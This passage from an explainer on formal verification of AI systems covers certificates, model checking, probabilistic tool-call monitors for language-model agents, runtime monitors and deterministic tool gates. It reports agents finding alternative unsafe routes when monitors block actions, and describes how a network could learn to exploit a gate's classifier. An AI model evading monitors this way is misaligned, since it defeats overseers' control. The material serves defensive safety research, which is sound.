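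Training may also produce a certificate. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that if a policy meets its requirement with probability 1, then under suitable rewards and some further conditions, a constant minus its value function is a valid certificate. They confirmed this on a small grid world, where they could calculate value functions exactly. A value function learned from experience is approximate, so it would still need to pass the check.

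These methods share their central proof rule with quantitative program logics, but they are not program logics because they start from equations of motion and have no rules for analyzing a program statement by statement. They are also still far from handling language-model agents, whose state can include thousands of words.

### Model checking a trained policy

Model checking runs the network instead of analyzing its internals. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used, starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no new states remain. Storm then calculates the probability that the policy meets its requirement. The method works for any network that is fast enough to run in every reachable state, though the number of states remains the main obstacle.

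The requirements are written in PCTL, a language for probabilities of events over time. For example, the probability that a robot reaches its goal without colliding must be at least 0.99. In 18 runs with two language models and three small environments, every network the models wrote achieved the best possible probability.

A separate test required a policy to keep a fuel reserve. In one run, a language model corrected the policy's network using a list of optimal actions, which raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made the policy violate the requirement. One round of feedback from Storm fixed this. A policy can therefore make fewer mistakes and still become less safe, if the remaining mistakes occur in states that matter. In a finite model, this method calculates the same number as wp(C, [F]), but from a list of states instead of with proof rules.

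### Bounding violations by language-model agents

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use tools such as file commands and email. Before each tool call, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a security rule, and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

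In the main example, an agent redacts file a, appends file b and sends the result to an outside company. Classifiers estimate that a contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool might fail only when a is sensitive and b is not, which gives the highest possible probability of a leak, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

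The monitor thus takes the worst case over all couplings of the events, unlike the Kantorovich distance, which takes the best case. An exact calculation for n facts involves up to 2ⁿ cases, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, which takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average to compute for two sets of agent tasks. The tools' failure rates come from testing; for example, if a redaction tool makes no errors in 300 trials, its failure rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence.

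On recorded agent runs, the monitor blocked every call whose exact worst-case probability was too high, and at least 98% of the calls it blocked met that criterion. But the probabilities of sensitive data and tool failure were random numbers, so the tests measured the accuracy of the calculation, not how many real leaks the monitor would stop.

The bound applies to one sequence of tool calls and does not depend on why the agent made them, but it assumes that an attacker cannot change the tools' failure rates. In long runs the bound can approach 1 even if each failure is unlikely, because the worst case combines more and more of them. The monitor also has to be given a description of what each tool does to sensitive data, which is rarely clear in advance if the agent writes and runs its own scripts. The monitor is not a program logic either, because it combines Datalog, a language for deducing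 facts from other facts, with numerical optimization.

A quantitative program logic for such agents would need a formal definition of what their programs do. *PPDL* (2026) gives one for sequences of language-model and tool calls by treating them as probabilistic programs. Its purpose is to find better answers, but the same definition could be a starting point for proofs about harm.

### The formal languages in agent research

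Few researchers who work on agents use probabilities in their specifications. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, surveyed 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents:

| Basis of the method | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic | 13 |
| Heuristics and mixed methods | 9 |
| Automata and graphs | 4 |
| Theorem proving | 4 |
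| Probabilistic models | 1 |

Temporal logic expresses the order of events, for instance that a user must log in before reading any data. The only study with a probabilistic basis uses Markov chains, and no study uses a quantitative program logic. The counts are approximate because a later search found ten relevant studies that the survey missed.

Translating a requirement into any of these languages is also error-prone. On one benchmark, language models produced syntactically plausible descriptions in the planning language PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Those results are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. A wrong translation is especially harmful because the proof that follows can be correct and still establish the wrong requirement.

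### Harms outside the model

A proof covers only harms that the program's variables can represent. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the most important harms, such as a new virus or large-scale manipulation, depend on human bodies and minds that nobody can model precisely. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a very simple bacterial cell for 20 minutes. Simulating the effects of a new virus would involve trillions of more complicated cells over a much longer time.

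This argument is strong against exact prediction, but an upper bound can require less modeling. For example, a rule against making any DNA sequence that resembles a known pathogen doesn't require simulating the human body. But it would miss unfamiliar pathogens, which are part of the critics' concern.

Optimization makes gaps in the harm function more serious. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate policies move damaged records to an archive, where the harm function does not count them. A policy chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of the ten. But if a developer chooses the policy with the lowest calculated harm, it is very likely to be one of them, and the proof that its calculated harm is low would still be correct.

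Blocking known kinds of harm may also lead agents to cause other kinds. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions by tool-using agents. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this result yet.

### Conservative models and narrow domains

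Defenders of formal guarantees reply that a model can be pessimistic instead of accurate. With demonic choice or a set of candidate models, the bound holds as long as the real environment is among the possibilities. This assumes much less than exact prediction, but pessimism helps only with harms that the model includes. For example, raising the probability of damaged records does not account for leaked passwords if the model omits them. A designer could count every outcome outside the model as the worst possible harm, but would then need an upper limit on the probability of such an outcome.

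Another reply is to verify only systems in narrow, well-understood domains. This assumes that the system stays within its domain and does no important harm outside it. The tilt-rotor certificate, for example, covers the aircraft's forward and vertical motion but not a collision with another aircraft. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, one layer checks whether the robot is still in a situation where its guarantees hold, and restricts or stops it if not. The assumption then becomes another contract, which depends on sensors with their own error rate.

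Operators can also test the world model while the system is running. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, propose a monitor that places imaginary bets against a certificate. In their example, a robot moves 0.01 closer to its target with probability 3/4 and slips 0.01 away from it with probability 1/4 in each step, so its distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. On a slope, the robot may slip more often than the model assumes.

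The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At the maximum stake, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75. If the slip probability is 1/4, the average factor is 1, and the wealth has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off when the model is correct. If the robot slips in half of its steps, the wealth typically passes 20 after about 22 steps.

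This works well for frequent, small deviations. But if the probability of a catastrophe rose from one in a billion to one in a million per step, the change would probably go undetected until a catastrophe happened.

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a related limit. In a general unknown environment, samples alone cannot certify that an agent will reach its goal with probability 1, because a path to a dead end may be too rare to appear in them. A known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition removes the problem, though the bound is itself an assumption about the world. If the bound is 0.001, for example, a transition that has not occurred in 3,000 tries probably does not exist.

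### Restricting what the agent can do

A designer can limit the effects of the network's choices instead of predicting them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in common agent benchmarks carry out any well-formed request, even if the company's rules forbid it. An agent can then cancel a non-refundable booking if the language model misses a rule. The paper's remedy is a deterministic check, or gate, in front of the tool.

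For the maintenance agent, a gate could make a backup before every change and refuse any command that would delete the backup. It could also allow at most one irreversible change to a single record per job. Each job then damages at most one record beyond repair. As with the harm filter described earlier, the proof would not depend on which commands the network sends, so it needs neither a contract for the network nor millions of trials.

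If the gate relies on a classifier to recognize damaging commands, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of damaging commands in tests, each command can damage at most one record, and the gate allows 20 commands per job. The expected harm is then at most 0.02 records per job, even if every command is an attempt to do damage. But a network that has learned to exploit the classifier could choose the commands that the classifier misses, and the measured rate would no longer apply.

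Every effect that matters has to pass through the gate, and harm must be detectable from the request alone. A database with a fixed set of operations can meet both conditions. They are much harder to meet for an agent that runs its own scripts or talks to people, because the harm a message does depends on what its readers do next.
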